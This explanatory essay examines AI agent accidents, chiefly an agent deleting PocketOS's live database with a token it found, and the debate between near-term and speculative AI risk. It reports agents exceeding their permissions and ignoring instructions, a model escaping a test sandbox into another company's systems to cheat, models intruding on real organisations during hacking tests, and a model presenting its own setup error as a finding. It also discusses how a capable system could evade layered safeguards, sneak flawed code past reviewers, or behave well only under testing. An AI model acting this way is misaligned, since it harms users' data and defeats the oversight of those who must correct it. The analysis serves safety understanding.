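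Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply as a confession. In the reply, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This reply is much weaker evidence than the request to Railway and the token used for it. A model asked to explain an action produces a plausible explanation from the text it has, and by then that text included the deletion and Crane's question. The explanation may be correct, but Replit's agent gave an equally confident answer about the rollback, and it was wrong.

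### Who was at fault

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and the standing rules of both Cursor and PocketOS prohibited such commands. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's power could have been limited. Crane says that every Railway token had almost unlimited power. Abdelwahab says that customers could create tokens limited to one project or even one environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

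Limiting the token to one environment might not have helped, because apparently this would not have restricted what the agent could do there. A token for managing web domains probably needs access to the live system, since customers' domains point to it, so the agent could still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, nobody made that decision, because the agent found the token by itself. But PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, without knowing how much the token allowed. Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Some programmers who discussed the case online therefore put most of the blame on Crane, for not understanding a service the whole business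 depended on.

Tom's Hardware notes that Railway appears to admit some fault. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so this change alone would probably have reduced the accident to a brief interruption.

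Each of these parties could have prevented the loss, and most of the fixes did not require a better model. A token restricted to domains, a delay before deletion, or a recent backup that PocketOS could restore without outside help would have prevented most of the harm.

### Why capable models still make such mistakes

Crane stresses that PocketOS was using what he considered the best model on the market. Stronger models released since then are still unreliable at some kinds of work.

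The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work and grades the results as it would an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested in the November 2026 round met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in how much of their work a person would have to correct.

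One mistake from the previous round resembles the PocketOS case. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Running the experiment took considerable skill, but GPT-6 Astra did not check whether its own settings had caused the result.

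Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement. Deleting a volume is technically easy, but it is hard to judge whether anyone still needs it.

Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. The Decoder reports that in another benchmark of office work, weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. Whether a volume belongs to the live system can be such a detail. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

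Small error rates also add up over a long task, as they do over Starlink's manoeuvres. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, a 100-step task has a 90% chance of being error-free, and a 1,000-step task only 37%. Agents correct many of their own errors, and most of the rest are harmless. But if a company switches to a model that is ten times more reliable and gives its agents ten times as much work, destructive mistakes will happen as often as before.

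### Agents and physical equipment

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a language-model agent causing a large physical accident. This is only weak evidence that such agents are safe around machinery, since few of them appear to control it directly. Grid operators, for example, use machine learning mainly for forecasting. Small accidents inside factories may also never become public.

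The best-documented physical cases are tests. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms were told to carry out five dangerous tasks. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each system faced each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

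The two reports must be counting different things, because 22 refusals in 300 trials would leave 93%, not 97%. RoboHarm also tested whether models obey harmful orders, not how often they make mistakes carrying out reasonable ones. It does show that a model's refusal is a poor safeguard for machinery.

Agents can also reach industrial equipment by breaking in. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

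People remain a more immediate danger to some infrastructure than AI agents. In September 2026, researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were using the site to communicate. In separate incidents at about the same time, human saboteurs attacked Germany's power grid (Machine, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid*, 2026).

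An agent could cause physical harm without controlling any machinery. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospital services and emergency dispatch by disabling ordinary computers. An agent that deleted a hospital's patient records could do similar damage on a smaller scale.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Crane mainly recommends putting safeguards in the systems that receive an agent's requests, where the agent cannot ignore them. A token should allow only the actions, environment and data that a task requires. It should also expire soon, so that a powerful token left in an old file no longer works.

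Railway now offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set prevents an agent from inventing new kinds of action, but the agent can still do damage by using an approved tool on the wrong database. Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Delays and backups limit the damage from mistakes. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. This works well for data, because a service can hide a file for 48 hours before deleting it. Many physical actions have no equivalent. Once a valve has released chemicals or two satellites have collided, nobody can undo it.

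Engineers fit such equipment with interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action whatever the software commands. For instance, a switch on a robot's safety cage can cut the motor's power when someone opens the door. Popular AI argues that robots under AI control need physical limits of this kind. The interlock has to be independent of the controller, because a fault in a shared sensor can make both fail at once (a common-mode failure). An interlock that the agent can switch off also gives little protection.

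Stopping a machine safely also takes planning. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers should decide in advance what a robot must do when it loses its authorisation to act. An arm that lets go when its power fails is safe if it is empty, but if it is holding an engine over someone's workbench, it will drop the engine.

SaaStr recommends that agents begin with very few permissions and receive more as they prove reliable. An agent might at first only read data, then suggest changes, then make changes that people can reverse. This resembles a staged software release, except that each stage increases the agent's authority instead of the number of computers running the software.

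Showing that an agent is reliable takes many actions. If it completes *n* independent actions without a serious error, its owner can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean actions support only a rate below 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean actions, and that evidence would be weaker for a new model or a different kind of task.

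### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Governments have begun to address AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, switches and turbines. On 3 December 2025, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other agencies published joint guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom.

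The guidance has four principles: operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for the job, set up clear governance, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. It also advises against using language models to make safety decisions in operational technology. The guidance is voluntary and carries no penalty for operators that ignore it.

CISA warns in particular that AI may bypass established safety processes, and that a model of an industrial process can drift, becoming less accurate over time. Suppose a model learns to recognise a failing pump from the vibration of new pumps. As the pumps age and their normal vibration changes, the model may raise false alarms or miss real faults, although nobody has changed the software.

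The EU AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that supply such systems must assess risks, keep logs, meet standards for accuracy and robustness, and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

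The Act would not have covered either deletion, because a database of executives or car bookings is not a safety component. Its list of critical infrastructure also does not mention satellites. For infrastructure that the Act does cover, whether it applies to an AI system will depend heavily on the meaning of "safety component". The preamble describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A narrow reading of this description might exclude an AI system that runs the water pumps. However, the legal definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property.

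### The problem with human approval

Many of these proposals rely on a person approving dangerous actions, but people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading. The EU AI Act calls this "automation bias" and requires suppliers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous request will arrive about once every 50 days, and a person who approves everything without looking will be right 99.99% of the time.

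Crane complained that Railway asked for no confirmation. Some programmers objected that if Railway's system had replied "Are you sure?", the agent would have answered yes. Crane's proposal avoids this by requiring a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a person by text message or email.

The best reply to the first objection is to ask for approval much less often. Suppose only one in 500 of the agent's requests is for an irreversible action, and all the dangerous requests are in this group. If the agent needs approval only for irreversible actions, a person will see about two requests per five-day week instead of 200 a day. One in 20 of these will be dangerous instead of one in 10,000, so reading them carefully becomes worthwhile.

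The approval request also has to contain the right information. The PocketOS agent identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and a busy person might easily have approved a request that did the same. A useful request would have said that the volume held the live database and that deleting it would also delete its backups. The hosting service should supply this information, because an agent that has mistaken live data for test data will repeat the mistake in its request.

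Even careful people will miss some dangerous requests, so approval works best alongside a delay. If reviewers stop half of the dangerous deletions and someone notices 90% of the rest during a 48-hour delay, 5% will become permanent. Neither safeguard suits a machine that must act within seconds, such as the equipment that protects a power grid.

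## The dispute over near-term and speculative AI risk

People disagree about how much accidents such as blackouts and deleted databases matter compared with the dangers of highly capable AI, even when they agree about what happened. Some researchers think that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, distracts from machines that already do harm. Others regard today's accidents as minor next to the harm a capable misaligned system could do. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well people recover from accidents, and partly about which risks deserve money and attention.

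### Machines that are too dumb

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks any danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), he writes that such machines pose a threat "to individual humans, but not to humanity".

Bundy rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will surpass people. The AI systems he describes were brilliant at one task and useless at everything else. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could not move a piece on a real board. He thinks the danger is that people see a machine excel at one task and then trust it with others. A diagnostic program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. Bundy wants designers to build systems that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and warn the user.

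His evidence that AI systems are narrow is out of date, since a single general-purpose model now writes software, analyses data and operates other programs. His point about misplaced trust has held up better. In 2003, for example, FirstEnergy's operators trusted a very simple alarm program that had gone silent.

The division between individuals and humanity also leaves out a wide range of harms in the middle. The 2003 blackout, for example, cut off power to about 50 million people. Even if Bundy is right that dumb machines will not end civilisation, they could still cause disasters on the scale of a country.

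Bundy allows one exception, a dumb machine that controls weapons of mass destruction. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 US proposal to detect Soviet missiles from space and destroy them with lasers before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no person could have checked its decisions. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to overrule them.

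In that scenario, the machine makes only the first mistake, and governments cause the rest of the harm by retaliating against each other. A simple system can therefore start a conflict between intelligent opponents even if it is not intelligent itself.

### AI as a normal technology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be very large but to take decades, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes have serious consequences.

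Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates capability from power, defined as the ability to change one's environment, which is close to authority. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can control how much power it gets. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt this, and concentrate on giving AI the right aims.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the main responsibility for accidents on the companies that build and use AI, with regulation to fill the gaps. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo has prospered and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They also argue that a system has to prove reliable in minor roles long before anyone lets it make important decisions.

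The 737 MAX fits that last claim poorly. Late in development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far its flight-control software could move the plane's stabilizer, and it did not test the full movement in a simulator. This happened in an industry that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a good example of safety regulation. The PocketOS agent also gained its access without first being shown to be reliable, because it found a powerful token by accident. The rest of their account fits the MAX better, since regulators grounded the fleet and Boeing repaired the software.

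Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing in advance to reduce the damage from a shock and recover sooner. They admit that although a careless company normally goes out of business eventually, a big enough one "might take down civilization with it". They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. Nothing close to this has happened; the CrowdStrike file reached less than 1% of Windows machines. But their optimism depends on no single system affecting too many devices.

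### Catastrophe without superintelligence

A third group thinks AI could cause a catastrophe without a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The decisive route is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

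Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040, in which several problems make one another harder to solve. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

A thought experiment cannot show how likely this is. Much depends on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose new disruptions add 5 units of damage each year. If people repair half of the outstanding damage every year, the total levels off at 10 units. If they repair only 5%, it levels off at 100. Orbital debris accumulates in much the same way, with atmospheric drag gradually removing it.

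People restored service within days or weeks of the 2003 and 2025 blackouts and the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages, so those failures are weak evidence for the accumulative route. Public trust may recover much more slowly, but it is much harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harms such as growing inequality and the decline of the free press, but they think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

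*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), identifies institutions as the weak point. It describes how a programming error at OpenAI reversed a training signal, so that a model learned to produce the most explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The essay argues for taking seriously a future in which politicians order laboratories to switch off safety filters, and laboratories skip a protective technique because it adds 2% to costs.

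"Low-competence" describes the people in these scenarios. The AI systems are slightly better than humans in the relevant fields, and they slowly develop a dangerous virus with help from humans. The essay is therefore evidence about how little capability a catastrophe might require, but that is still far more than a relay or a satellite's steering program has.

A reader's comment beneath it describes a risk closer to that of simple machines. The commenter imagines programs that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code, which fill the internet with scams and faulty software until it is almost unusable. The commenter calls this "internet kessler syndrome". Such a disaster would partly limit itself, because AI development also depends on working computers.

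People can also supply the planning that a machine lacks. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried out its builders' aims and had none of its own. People with harmful aims could do far more damage with a much more capable tool, even if it never formed a plan. That is a reason to worry before AI systems become fully independent agents. It does not show that simple systems are enough to cause such damage, because the tool in this argument is extremely capable at its task.

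### Systems that adapt to countermeasures

Those who worry most about misaligned AI usually start from two ideas that Kasirzadeh associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable system could pursue almost anything. The other is that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many different goals. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible eliminates people because they might turn it off.

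Reason tells the same story as a warning about dumb machines, although the machine in it outwits everyone on Earth. It uses "dumb" to mean that the machine's goal is foolish, whereas a relay is dumb because it cannot plan. Popular versions of the argument often confuse these meanings, so evidence about relays seems to support a claim about a paper-clip machine that can outwit people.

The main reason to consider a capable misaligned system more dangerous is that it could respond to whatever people did to stop it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has contrasted it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. Such a system might behave well during testing because it expected its developers to correct or delete it otherwise, in which case passing the test would be poor evidence of safety.

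Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. This reply is strongest if detection tools improve at least as fast as the ability to deceive.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, he argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He cites a 2026 test in which an OpenAI model escaped its supposedly secure environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the relevant safeguards and asked the model to attempt advanced attacks. According to Kaplan, the model used the break-in to cheat on the test, finished its task and reported the results.

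Kaplan is right that the model showed no wish for freedom, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on one. His paper-clip machine also follows its instructions, and it harms people because doing so helps it complete its task. The model that broke into another company to get a better test result followed the same pattern on a very small scale. So although the incident is good evidence that machines don't spontaneously rebel, it does little to show that they won't take harmful steps toward an assigned goal.

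### Whether damage ends when people step in

Damage from a simple system may continue after people switch it off, which weakens the argument that an off switch makes such systems less worrying. The PocketOS agent did no further harm once it had stopped, but fragments from a satellite collision would stay in orbit even if the software were working again.

Physical processes can therefore continue a disaster without any machine, but they do not adapt to efforts to stop it. Removing a dead rocket stage from a fragment's path is a lasting improvement because the fragment does not change orbit in response. A repair against an adaptive opponent may last only until the opponent finds another route.

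Recovery is easier without an opponent, but people still have to do the work. Removing large dead objects could help stabilise the most crowded orbits, for example, but somebody has to pay for it. Recovery also depends on help from undamaged places. Spain restarted parts of its grid with power from neighbouring regions, which it could not have done if those regions had failed too.

None of the blackouts, computing outages or satellite collisions on record came close to threatening human survival. To do that, a simple system would probably have to trigger or worsen some other danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly examines how existing kinds of AI could raise or lower the risk from sources that researchers had already identified. Nuclear war is the clearest example. A false alarm, or the loss of the satellites that detect missile launches,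 could lead governments into a conflict in which each side adapts to the other. People trying to recover from the original failure would then face an opponent, even though the failure itself involved none.

### Limits on authority against a capable system

Limits on authority are the most promising point of agreement, because they do not depend on why a system misbehaves. An access token that can only change web domains cannot delete a database, whether the agent using it is confused or hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems only the access each task requires, making actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for trading after automated trading programs contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

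These limits are weaker against a system that can look for a way around them. Suppose three independent safeguards each stop nine dangerous actions in ten. A system that doesn't look for a way around them would get past all three once in 1,000 attempts on average. A more capable system that could work on one safeguard at a time, and keep its progress after passing each one, would need about 30 attempts, or 10 for each safeguard.

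Monitoring reduces the capable system's advantage over the blind one. If every failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting someone who shuts the system down, the blind system eventually gets through about 1% of the time and the capable one about 15%. With a 50% chance of an alert, these figures fall to about 0.2% and 0.6%. Safeguards that only block an action are therefore much less effective against a capable system than safeguards that also report the attempt.

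A capable system might also use people to get around limits on what it can do. An agent that cannot change a program itself could write code with a hidden flaw and rely on a busy reviewer to approve it. It might also persuade someone to give it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, a rule that requires human permission will offer less protection than it appears to.

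Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the company's own models, has a similar weak point. It concludes that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. Its overall case therefore relies heavily on the separate claim that severe misalignment of this general kind is very unlikely to exist.

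Some physical limits hold no matter how intelligent the AI system is. An interlock on a robot's cage will work against any program that has no access to it. But many valuable uses of AI require broad access to software, where clean separation is harder to build.

### Whether greater capability lowers the risk

A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes per action, but its owners may use it much more. If its error rate falls tenfold while the number of actions rises a hundredfold, it will make ten times as many mistakes in total.

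| | Earlier system | More capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors per day | 1 | 10 |

Total errors rise tenfold, even though each action is ten times safer. To keep the total at one a day, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000.

Expected damage could rise by more or less than ten times. In the formula for expected damage, each error's harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average number of further failures each failure causes. If owners connect the new system to more equipment and *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5 and expected damage rises 25-fold. If the new system instead catches every error before it spreads, the multiplier falls to 1 and expected damage rises only fivefold. Greater authority would also raise the harm from each error.

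More errors can be acceptable if the extra work is valuable enough. The comparison also changes when machines replace people instead of adding new activity. Kaplan notes that road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and thinks self-driving vehicles could cut the social and economic toll by 80% to 90%. If the toll per kilometre fell by 90%, people would have to travel ten times as far to bring the total back to its present level, which is unlikely. The amount of work given to an office agent has no such natural limit, because a company can give it tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

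This calculation covers only honest mistakes. Greater capability can make those rarer, but it also raises the chance that misaligned actions succeed. If better training halved the number of harmful attempts, but each attempt's chance of success rose from 1% to 10%, successful attempts would still increase fivefold.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Bundy and Kaplan both say that worry about superintelligence draws attention away from problems they consider more real. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which quotes the editorial, asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

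The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI.

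Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment concern about AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

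In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest distraction. After correction for the study's many comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

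Their experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, not how governments divide their budgets or which problems researchers choose to study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same point and describes the wider question as contested. Even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a regulator still has to divide a limited number of inspectors between them. Participants were also most concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about attention to satellites or power grids.

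*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI, which then drew attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. The paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if such talk dealt only with imaginary future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

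The two sides conflict more strongly over some policies. A government worried about superintelligence might allow only a few licensed companies to build powerful models, because a few companies are easier to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor object that many products would then depend on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. This shared dependence makes a common-mode failure possible. Wider access would reduce this danger but make a dangerous model harder to contain. Reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the defences of infrastructure avoid this conflict, because they should help whichever side is right.

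### What counts as speculative after 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, but further observation could settle the question. For example, early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement today can show whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss.

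Under this definition, a risk can be both near-term and speculative. A debris cascade in the orbits around 550 km is one example. Satellites already fill those orbits, but nobody knows for certain whether the orbits are past the threshold for runaway collisions. Better data on fragments and drag could resolve much of that uncertainty.

Observations in 2026 made parts of the misalignment argument less speculative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, after tests that were meant to be sealed were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. It reports that a model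 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

The figures show that AI systems sometimes cross boundaries their developers meant them to respect. But all of these models were taking hacking tests, so the figures are little evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work, and they don't show a hidden plan.

Anthropic's stated level of concern has also changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report rated the risk from misalignment as low. The two reports cover different models and use different methods, so the comparison is only a rough sign of an increase.

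METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 2026 rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would reveal any higher risk.

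Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

The reasoning behind the rating matters more for this dispute than the rating. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough, further progress will remove that protection. The opposite is true of accidents, because a more capable model is usually safer per action. A good safety record with today's models would also be weak evidence about later ones, because it might reflect inability rather than good aims.

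A second review suggests that this protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
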